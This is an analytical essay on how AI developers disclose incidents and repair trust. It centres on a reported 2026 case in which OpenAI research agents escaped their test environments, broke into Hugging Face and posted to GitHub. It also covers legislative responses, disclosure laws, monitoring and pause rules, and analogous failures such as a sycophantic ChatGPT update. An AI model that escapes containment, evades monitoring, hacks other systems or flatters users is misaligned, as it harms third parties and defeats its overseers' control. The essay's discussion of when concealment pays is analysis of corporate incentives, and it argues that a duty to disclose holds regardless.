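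The evidence of concealment is much weaker than in the Cruise case. OpenAI announced its responsibility two days after it detected the activity and one day after it made the connection with Hugging Face. It published the late-May sighting 36 days after that announcement. The published timeline is consistent with either the company holding back embarrassing facts or investigators needing weeks to reconstruct what thousands of agents had done.

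The central question is who understood the May sighting, and when. If senior managers understood it and carried on, they accepted a known danger. If the information never reached them, OpenAI had a serious organisational problem but had not knowingly ignored a warning. OpenAI's account supports the second version, but outsiders have not been able to check it fully. OpenAI invited Redwood Research and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to examine how the models behaved. According to METR (2026), OpenAI limited this review to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the review did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own investigation.

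The two organisations still had unusual access. Redwood Research praised OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and called the exercise an "excellent precedent". Their review is good evidence of what the agents did in July, but it can't establish what OpenAI's managers knew in May.

### The Senate inquiry and the White House accord

*Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported on 10 September that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, was investigating OpenAI. Hawley called the company's conduct before the breach "reckless" and accused it of leaving important details out of its report. He complained that the outside reviewers had seen too little of what led to the attack. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to hand over internal communications and explain its leaders' decisions. OpenAI replied publicly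 that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

Hawley acted seven weeks after OpenAI took responsibility but only about two weeks after it published the missed warnings, and he wrote that "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted him. This suggests the missed warnings mattered more to him than the breach. But Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned that same week with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, and Hawley's letter also cited warnings of that kind. Hawley was also promoting his own bill. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes him and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal pressing for a vote on it.

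The White House chose a gentler approach. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's findings. The accord left open the possibility of making these steps law. Some companies were already taking some of them.

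Trump called his voluntary accord with top AI leaders on AI standards "morally binding". He also predicted that the companies would police one another, though it was unclear how anyone would enforce the agreement (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The same day, he promised not to support "guardrails" on AI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

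Judging by how much discretion the administration left the companies, its trust in them had hardly fallen. It asked for more checks but let the companies carry them out. Hawley's demand for internal documents shows much less trust, but a senator's letter does not stop a company from training a model. California's DMV could take Cruise's taxis off the road because Cruise needed its permission. OpenAI needed no comparable federal permit for its internal tests, so the absence of a suspension is weak evidence of how much officials trusted it.

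Congress did not act before the November elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a lack of consensus and a president opposed to regulation. A day later, Everett and Gold wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the chance to pass anything before the vote was almost gone. By late September, the only plausible measure was a weak one on AI's electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

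The elections gave Democrats control of the next Congress. In November, Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to pass safeguards quickly. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) cited unauthorised cyberattacks by AI models as part of the background to their plans. Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any law would still have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need many Republican votes or the president's agreement.

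### What was already under way

Much of this activity began before the breach. On 8 June, six weeks before OpenAI's announcement, PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) described a growing number of proposals. Two days later, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a panel of House Democrats was already choosing AI policies to pursue if the party won in November. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, though some would have helped the industry grow.

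California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI safety bills in September 2026, one on independent assessments of new models and the other on a register of AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both in 2025, before the breach, so it can't have inspired the bills, though it may have made them easier to sign.

LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites people close to the negotiations over a bipartisan Senate bill who said that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for the bill. A resignation is sudden and easy to report, and it can direct attention to existing evidence even though it reveals no new malfunction. The White House accord had several purposes. The meeting that produced it also dealt with local opposition to data centres, and polls at the time were showing growing public worry about AI.

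The breach fits Birkland's definition fairly well because it was sudden and rare, and it suggested that worse could follow. But the harm fell mainly on one technology company, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. The most serious facts also came out five weeks late. The breach's clearest effect was to give lawmakers a concrete example of agents breaking into a company, which allowed Hawley to ask what would happen if agents broke into a bank.

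Comparing bills from before and after 21 July would be one way to estimate the breach's effect. If the breach mattered, new bills should deal more often with containing models during testing, which is what failed at OpenAI. Older bills on containment should also have gained sponsors faster than bills on subjects such as AI and jobs. A general rise in the number of AI bills would be poor evidence, because that number was already rising in June.

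### Serious incidents that changed little

The Cruise, Tesla, Grok and Boeing cases are well known partly because officials acted. Suppose 100 serious incidents occur and five lead to major official action. If writers cover all five and only five of the other 95, half of the published cases will involve major official action, although the true rate is 5%. Estimating that rate would require a list of incidents that someone compiled without knowing how officials responded.

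These histories omit cases in which regulators let a product stay in use after a fatal crash, but some are easy to find. The 737 MAX fleet kept flying after the first crash, even though it killed more people than the second. The second crash mattered more because a shared cause then became much more likely. The investigation into the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 also ended without a recall.

Concealment or delay doesn't guarantee a strong reaction. In 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax waited about six weeks to announce that hackers had stolen personal data on some 147 million people. Congress held hearings, and the company later agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims. But Congress passed no general law on data security, and its main response was to let people freeze their credit files for free. Equifax remained central to American lending, where people can't easily stop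 a credit bureau from collecting their data.

The day before OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped from its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentioned this only as background. Both models had escaped OpenAI's controls, but only one had broken into another company, Hugging Face, which had already told the public and the police.

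## Evidence on disclosing incidents

OpenAI announced the GitHub escape itself, and the news seems to have done it little harm. No company can count on the same outcome, because disclosing an incident may destroy trust that would have lasted if nobody had found out. But a company that conceals an incident risks a larger loss, because if the facts emerge, it has to answer for the concealment as well as the failure.

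### When concealment pays

Let *d* be the trust a company loses by disclosing an incident, *D* the trust it loses if somebody else discovers an incident it has concealed, and *p* the probability of discovery. The expected loss from concealment is *pD*, so in expected trust, concealment pays only if

*pD* < *d*

Suppose disclosing an incident would lower trust in a company by 5 points, and being caught concealing it would lower trust by 40. The expected loss of trust is the same either way if the probability of discovery is 12.5%. At 30%, concealment lowers trust by 12 points on average, so disclosure is the better choice. At 5%, concealment lowers trust by only 2 points on average.

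The decision to disclose an incident can depend on how far ahead a manager looks. If an incident has a 2% chance of leaking each month, the chance that it leaks within six months is about 11%, so concealment seems the better choice. Within three years, the chance rises to about 52%. An executive who expects to leave soon may therefore prefer to conceal an incident even if doing so will hurt the company later.

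The probability that an incident becomes known also depends on who else knows about it. Because Hugging Face had already reported the July intrusion, OpenAI could hardly have expected to keep its part secret. A fault that one internal team notices and fixes is much easier to hide.

The duty to disclose does not depend on this sum, which counts only trust in the company and leaves out the people the incident may harm. The sum favours concealment when discovery is unlikely, but in those cases the people affected have no other way to find out. A patient who received the wrong dose needs to know, however disclosure affects the hospital's reputation. Trust that survives only because the company hid an incident is also poorly calibrated.

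Laws can change the sum. Fines for concealment raise *D*, protection for whistleblowers raises *p*, and a confidential channel to a regulator lowers *d*.

### Companies that break their own bad news

When an organisation announces its own bad news before anyone else does, researchers call it "stealing thunder". Trial lawyers do the same when they reveal a weakness in their client's case before the other side can. In a typical experiment, all participants learn of the same incident, some from the company and others from a third party such as a newspaper, and then rate the company.

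In three experiments in *Softening the blow* (2013), self-disclosure considerably reduced the damage to companies with a poor reputation. It made no difference for companies with a good one, perhaps because readers already believed those companies were honest.

Whether disclosure preserves trust may also depend on the kind of incident. *An experimental study into the effects of self disclosure* found that a brand kept more trust when it revealed its own moral failing than when a third party did, but not when the problem was a harmful product. This distinction roughly matches the one between integrity and competence violations. The finding does not necessarily contradict the accountant experiment, in which denying an accusation of dishonesty worked better than apologizing. The accountant's guilt was in doubt, while readers in this study learned of the misconduct regardless of who announced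 it.

Confirming such differences requires large samples, but studies often use small ones. *Should the shady steal thunder?* varied the timing of the news, the organisation's reputation and the type of crisis at the same time, so each version had only about 34 of the 273 Dutch participants.

A disclosure may also lose its benefit if it looks like public relations. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that stealing thunder was effective when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. Culture could also matter. Zhou and Shin's *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?* compared six pairs of real cases from Western and non-Western countries and concluded that the strategy may not be equally effective everywhere.

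These experiments support the claim that *D* is often larger than *d*, but they can't show whether disclosing an incident is better for a company overall than concealing it, because every group in them hears the bad news. If the concealment worked, most customers would never hear it. The experiments may also underestimate *D*, because a newspaper can report an incident without suggesting that the company hid it. Readers would probably react more strongly if they learned that managers had known for months.

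Experiments on AI have focused on how a chatbot apologises for or corrects its own error, and much less on whether its developer announces an incident before a journalist does. Research on disclosing the use of AI is better known. In 13 experiments, *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people who disclosed using AI in their work were trusted less than people who said nothing about it. Using AI is not a failure, so this result is poor evidence about what happens when a developer admits a failure.

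### Hospitals that admitted their mistakes

Medicine provides several years of evidence from real institutions. Since 2001, the University of Michigan Health System has told patients about medical errors and offered them compensation. Lawyers had long warned hospitals that admitting errors would invite lawsuits.

Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues compared claims against the health system between 1995 and 2007 in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*. After the program began, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits, a drop of 36%. Lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75, and the typical time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 to 0.95 years. The average monthly cost of liability fell by about 59%.

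The programme may not have caused all of this. Malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study, and the study had no comparison hospital. The university also employed its own doctors and ran its own insurance, which made it easier to admit fault and pay quickly. Its researchers concluded only that a hospital can introduce such a programme "without increasing liability claims and costs", as quoted in HealthLeaders, a trade publication.

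Later work supports that modest version better than the dramatic one. *Medical Error Disclosure Program Cuts Costs, Claims* (Joszt, 2014) describes a follow-up that also found lower claim rates and costs, but it covered digestive medicine at the same university, so it isn't an independent replication. In a stronger test, Kachalia and colleagues (2018) followed four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programmes and compared them with hospitals that did not. Claims or legal costs improved at some of the four, most other measures showed no clear change, and none of the four did worse.

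Malpractice claims measure trust only indirectly, since a patient may accept a fair offer and still never return to the hospital. The Michigan programme also combined disclosure with compensation, so its results don't show what an AI company would gain from disclosing an incident in a blog post without offering compensation.

### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching an airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

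Since 1976, NASA has run a system for pilots, controllers and others in aviation to report errors and dangerous situations. Its staff remove anything that would identify the people involved. The FAA, which regulates US aviation, generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA could collect the reports more easily than the FAA because it has no power to take away a pilot's licence.

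The system has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that protection from punishment encourages people to report. Its effect on safety is harder to establish, since aircraft, radar and training all improved over the same period. The system provides almost no evidence about public trust, because few passengers read the reports.

Aviation shows that a problem can be disclosed publicly without identifying the person involved. NASA publishes many anonymised incident reports in a searchable database, so an airline can learn from an error without knowing who made it. After a fatal crash, however, government investigators publish their findings and name the airline.

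### Companies that lost their customers' data

In 2003, California became the first American state to make companies tell people about breaches of their personal data, and every state had a similar law by 2018. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared states before and after they adopted such a law, and estimated that the laws cut identity theft from data breaches by about 6%.

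Most customers seem to stay with a company after it notifies them of a data breach. In a 2016 survey of about 2,000 American adults by the research organisation RAND, 11% of those who had received a notification said they stopped dealing with the company, and 77% were highly satisfied with its response. Staying reflects reliance as much as trust, since leaving a bank or an insurer is a lot of trouble.

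Stock prices provide the closest thing to an estimate of both *d* and *D*. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7% after a disclosed attack and 3.6% after the discovery of a withheld one. With these figures in the formula, concealment would benefit a company only if the chance of discovery were below about 19%.

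The true gap is probably smaller, because companies tended to withhold the more serious attacks, which would have hurt their share price even if disclosed. Investors also care about fines and lost sales as well as honesty. The study still gives a reason to be sceptical of voluntary disclosure, because if companies withhold their worst incidents, the ones they publish will make them look safer than they are.

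### What the law requires of AI companies

For a long time, AI developers had few public procedures for reporting their own incidents. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI did publish regular reports on criminals and governments that had misused their models. Those reports are useful, but they damage trust in the company less than an account of its own failure would, because most of the blame falls on the people who misused the models.

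Several laws now limit developers' freedom to decide whether to disclose incidents. In the table, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The closest European equivalent is a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

| Rule | In effect | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incidents involving a frontier model | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
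| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents involving a frontier model | 72 hours after the company establishes, or has reason to believe, that one occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 August 2026, but see below | Serious incidents involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities, or in some cases the EU's AI Office |
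| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | Serious incidents involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

In California and New York, a company that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

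Article 73's duty to report incidents in high-risk AI systems probably has little practical effect until the rules on those systems apply, which is later than the article's own start date. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that a 2026 amendment postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Once they apply, a company that develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it will usually report to the AI Office, according to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

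The amendment did not delay the duties on general-purpose models. The AI Office could enforce them from August 2026 for new models and a year later for existing ones (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) replaces "without undue delay" with fixed reporting deadlines: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories also promise an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

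### Which incidents count

A short deadline does little good if the law doesn't cover the incident. Most categories of critical safety incident in SB 53 require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. One other category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke this and only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the threshold for catastrophic harm at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

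California’s SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Europe's rules may have a different gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duties in Article 55 apply once a company puts a model on the market, but OpenAI said the attack was driven mainly by an internal research model. The Code of Practice covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which suggests that it applies more widely, but the code is voluntary and can't extend the law.

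OpenAI announced its responsibility for the breach one day after making the connection, faster than any deadline in the table or the Code. But its team had seen agents on the internet in late May, and that took about three months to become public. The earlier event was closer to what the Code calls a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The Code has companies report data on near misses when they seem connected to a serious incident, so a near miss with no known later incident may never be reported to a regulator. The TWA crash shows why this is a weakness, because the useful warning came from the crew that survived.

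### Who gets to see the reports

Californians can't obtain a company's incident report through a public-records request. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets officials share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. CalMatters (2025) notes that even these recipients may get versions with trade secrets removed. New York's reports are also exempt from public disclosure, and the European code requires companies to report incidents to authorities but doesn't require them to publish the reports.

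Confidentiality has advantages. A detailed account of how agents broke into a server could help the next attacker, and a company may tell a regulator sooner if the news won't immediately become public. Legal risk also discourages disclosure. It helps that the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

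But the AI laws almost reverse aviation's approach, where minor errors are confidential and crashes are public. They keep reports of serious AI incidents confidential and mostly don't require reports of minor ones. This may help regulators judge companies, but it gives the public little new reason to trust either one. Knowles and Richards argued that public trust depends on enforcement people can see, and people can't see a regulator act on a confidential report.

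Clem Delangue of Hugging Face has called for a law requiring companies to publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Outsiders could then check a developer's account of an incident, though the records might need heavy editing to protect customers and security.

### Partial and late disclosure

A company can also admit the part of an incident that is about to come out and keep quiet about the rest. In the example with 5 and 40 points, suppose a partial account loses the company 4 points and leaves a 30% chance that the rest emerges, which would lose it another 40. The expected loss is 16 points, compared with 5 for full disclosure and 12 for silence with the same chance of discovery. Partial disclosure does better than silence only if it discourages people from looking further. If it halves the chance of discovery to 15%, the expected loss falls to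 10 points.

A company's first disclosure of a serious incident is more likely to start an investigation than to end one. The DMV obtained Cruise's full video after Cruise had briefed DMV officials, and Senator Hawley began his inquiry after OpenAI had revealed the missed warnings. The Next Web reported that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and 15 states told the company to preserve its documents.

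*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state sued on 16 November, accusing the company of deceiving the public about the breach and similar incidents. The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the attorney general's investigation and answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are true, OpenAI's conduct after the breach is a clearer integrity violation than anything in the published timeline of the breach itself.

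An incomplete report can be honest, because nobody knows everything in the first days. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* shows that European companies may send an incomplete report first and a full one later, and SB 53 lets companies amend theirs. The Code of Practice also makes a company record which of the required facts it doesn't yet have. If the company turns out to have had them, the regulator can prove concealment. Without such a record, a slow investigation is much harder to distinguish from a dishonest one.

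### How people might react to routine reports

If companies reported every small incident, the public could get used to them. That would be healthy if the incidents were minor, but dangerous if they were warning signs. People could also start to feel that AI is always failing. A monthly report could reduce that risk by giving the number of successful uses alongside the number of failures.

There is little direct evidence on which reaction is more common. The nuclear surveys give some reason for optimism, because standing policies changed trust more evenly than single events did. People may therefore credit a company for having a policy of regular reporting even if they dislike what each report contains, although none of the survey respondents had read twelve reports in a row.

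An anonymised report could reduce trust in companies that had no incidents. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish combined information about the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. A reader who learned that there were, for example, nine critical incidents, but not which companies had them, would have a reason to trust every company a little less.

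Regulators have more to gain from reports of small incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system for harmful patterns, and including minor failures can make the warning earlier. Suppose developers run 10,000 tests a month, an agent escapes its test environment in one test in 1,000, and one escape in 50 causes serious harm. If the escape rate doubles, a regulator that hears about every escape will see reports rise from about 10 a month to 20, and could notice within a month or two. A regulator that hears only about serious harm will see about five cases a year instead of two or three, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

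### Counting incidents

According to the California lawsuit, OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty losses of control in 10,000 tests would be a rate of 0.8%, while 80 in 10 million would be 0.0008%. If the count doubled while the number of tests quadrupled, the rate would halve, even though a headline could correctly report twice as many incidents.

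Incident counts are also hard to compare between companies. From July 2021 to May 2022, carmakers reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems to the car safety regulator NHTSA, and 273 of them involved Teslas. Tesla had many cars using such a system, and its cars sent crash data to the company automatically, while some rivals had to wait for a customer to complain. The agency warned that the figures did not account for the number of vehicles or the distance they had travelled.

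A higher count of reported incidents can be a good sign. *Trends in Healthcare Incident Reporting* (Hutchinson et al., 2009) found that English hospitals with higher reporting rates also tended to score better on measures of safety culture, and found no apparent link between reporting rates and death rates. A hospital with few reports may have few errors, or staff who are afraid to report them. Similarly, a developer that installs a better monitoring system will probably record more incidents in the first month.

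Error rates also have limits as a measure. If a company halves its error rate but serves ten times as many people, it harms five times as many, and a regulator should care about that total. A company could also lower its rate by running thousands of easy tests in which an agent has no opportunity to misbehave.

To compare one year with the next, a reader would need to know the number of incidents, the number of tests or uses, and how hard the company looked for incidents, and the definition of an incident would have to stay the same. The first annual incident report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law requires the report to cover the incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, but does not require it to include the number of tests or users they came from.

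## How companies and overseers can respond to failures

After a company discloses a failure, it still has to keep the failure from happening again and give people reason to believe it won't. *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* (Gillespie and Dietz, 2009) divides this work into four stages. In the immediate response, the company acknowledges the failure, expresses regret, and acts on any cause it already knows. It then diagnoses the failure, reforms whatever produced it, and evaluates whether the reforms worked.

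They argue that throughout these stages the company has to restrict itself so that the failure is harder to repeat, and also show new evidence of its ability, benevolence and integrity. Their framework is a theory, mainly about employees' trust in their employer. It suggests a sensible order of work but doesn't measure how much trust each stage restores. The evidence for individual steps varies a lot.

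| Step | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or limit the system | In experiments, trust recovered fully only after people saw good performance again | Indirect |
| Notify the people affected | Companies with a poor reputation lost less trust when they announced their own bad news | Moderate |
| Correct the harm | Fair behaviour restored trust in a money game, unless the partner had lied | Moderate between people, scarce for AI companies |
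| Explain the cause | Explanations helped in some experiments but lowered trust when they revealed bad priorities | Mixed |
| Compensate | Hospitals that paid patients faced fewer claims, but they also admitted their errors | Weak |
| Have outsiders verify the change | Auditors reported more truthfully when the companies they audited didn't choose or pay them | Strong for honest reporting, weak for trust |

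### Stopping the system

In late April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

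OpenAI could act this fast because it still had a working older version. But it had missed a chance to prevent the problem when some expert testers said before the release that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked the update, so the company released it. It later called this the wrong decision and promised that doubts about a model's behaviour could block a release even when its metrics were good.

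In the summer of 2026 the danger came from models that OpenAI had not yet released, so there was no older version to restore. After the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold. Besides the breach, OpenAI was responding to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have crossed the company's own threshold for critical hacking ability.

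In June, on-call staff received an alert and advised that the test could continue. The August changes included a useful rule for doubtful alarms. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and they should pause the work if they can't.

These changes didn't solve the problem immediately. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that by November, frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Under the August targets, however, giving that order could take up to an hour, with 30 minutes for an alert to reach staff and another 30 for them to decide.

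### Explaining what went wrong

In August and early September 2025, many users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had got worse. Some suspected the company of secretly weakening the model to save computing power, which would have been an integrity violation. Anthropic denied this and traced the problem to three bugs. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters in some answers and made Claude pick lower-quality responses too often.

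Users who believed the explanation had reason to think Anthropic less competent but no less honest. Its detail made it easier to believe, since engineers could judge whether such bugs would cause the problems they had seen. The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the account, although he thought Anthropic's reputation for reliability had taken "a notable hit".

Anthropic was late to explain a decline in the quality of Claude's output. One bug affected Claude from 5 August to 4 September (Willison, 2025). Anthropic announced on 12 September, in a series of public notices titled *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes, and it published the full account on 17 September. One user complained in a blog post, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), that people who relied on the tool had noticed the decline long before.

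Anthropic's first notice also said the longest-running bug affected a small percentage of requests, but such a bug can still affect a large share of users. If 1% of requests fail at random, someone who sends 50 has about a 40% chance of at least one failure. According to Anthropic's full account, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request sent to the wrong type of server. A company that wants its notice to match its customers' experience should give the share of users affected as well as the share of requests.

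OpenAI needed two attempts to explain the sycophantic update. Willison (2025) called its first statement "relatively thin" but was delighted by the second, which described how the company builds and tests its updates. It seems reasonable for a company to publish a short notice early and a full account later, provided it says when the full account will come. But one expert's approval is weak evidence of how millions of users will respond, since most of them will never read a technical report.

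### Correcting the harm and paying for it

The consulting firm Deloitte deployed AI, and its client suffered the consequences. In July 2025 it gave Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a report on the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report cited academic works that didn't exist and had errors in its summary of a court case. On 22 August, a journalist asked about the references.

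On 2 September, Deloitte (2025) told Australia's Department of Finance that its staff had used generative AI to shorten the case summary and to complete and format citations. It added that its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), knew the cause of the errors. Six days later, DEWR (2025) disputed this, replying that Deloitte had apologised at once but had never mentioned AI as the cause. It asked Deloitte to correct the record and repay the final instalment of the fee. Within three weeks, the dispute had shifted from bad footnotes to whether Deloitte had been candid.

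Deloitte delivered a corrected report on 26 September and repaid A$97,587, about 22% of its fee of roughly A$440,000. In a letter of 14 October, its chief executive apologised and took responsibility for the failure to review the report properly (Deloitte, 2025). The letter didn't mention AI or the disagreement over what the client knew, so it addressed the competence violation but not the suspected integrity violation.

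The refund was also weak evidence of good faith, because the client had to demand it. Deloitte said the errors didn't affect its findings. If so, a partial refund may have been fair to the department, but it did nothing for the academics whose names appeared on work they hadn't written. A company should work out who was harmed before deciding whom to pay. After the sycophantic update, for instance, restoring the old model protected future users but couldn't undo any decision someone had already made with ChatGPT's encouragement.

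### Letting outsiders check

Deloitte described its check of the corrected report as independent, but its own chief risk officer directed the review. The Department of Finance later asked how independent the reviewers were from the project team, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). A Deloitte employee from another office can find a false footnote, but the client had less reason to rely on that employee to judge whether Deloitte had been candid.

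OpenAI's plans for safety cases have a similar weakness. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called a full safety case "an aspirational north star" because new abilities emerging in AI models make the rigour of those industries hard to reach.

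Even an imperfect safety case is useful to outside reviewers because it gives them specific claims to challenge, such as "an agent in this environment cannot reach the internet". If OpenAI alone judges its safety case, the public mainly learns OpenAI's own opinion of it.

### Whether trust recovered

None of these companies has published a survey that tracked the affected people's trust from before the failure to after the response, and the available data are indirect.

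ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update, and the company reported 800 million that October. Average net trust in AI brands also rose during 2025. The episode therefore had no visible effect on use or public opinion, but most users may never have noticed it, so OpenAI may have had little trust to repair. Anthropic's net trust rose slightly over the year to April 2026, but that figure covers the general public and is almost no evidence of what the programmers who had complained thought.

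Contract data provide a better test for Deloitte, though they measure reliance rather than trust. The Department of Finance's *Use of consultants* (2026) gives the value of consultancy contracts the Australian government awarded to each large firm. The table compares Deloitte with two rivals.

| Firm | July 2024 to June 2025 | July to December 2025 | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
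| Deloitte | A$47.1m | A$11.8m | 25% |
| EY | A$39.0m | A$10.3m | 26% |
| KPMG | A$32.4m | A$34.7m | 107% |

The second period is only half as long, so a firm with steady business would score about 50%. Deloitte fell well short of that, but so did EY, which had no part in the faulty report. The figures therefore show no clear penalty for Deloitte. However, a few large contracts can change them a lot, and some of these awards came before the errors became public.

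Deloitte's later record is mixed. In October 2026, Western Australia's government demanded a quick refund for another Deloitte report with invented references (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). Deloitte had disclosed its use of AI in that report, which it had failed to do the first time, but the report also gave a total of A$399 million for costs that added up to A$659 million. The report dates from 2025, so it may not show how Deloitte works now.

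It is too early to judge OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach. Public worry about AI rose in September and California sued the company in November, but neither shows what would have happened without the pauses.

### Oversight when performance slips

Regulators need to notice when a company's product is slowly getting worse and put pressure on the company to improve it. If a company may be hiding something, they need to examine its internal operations.

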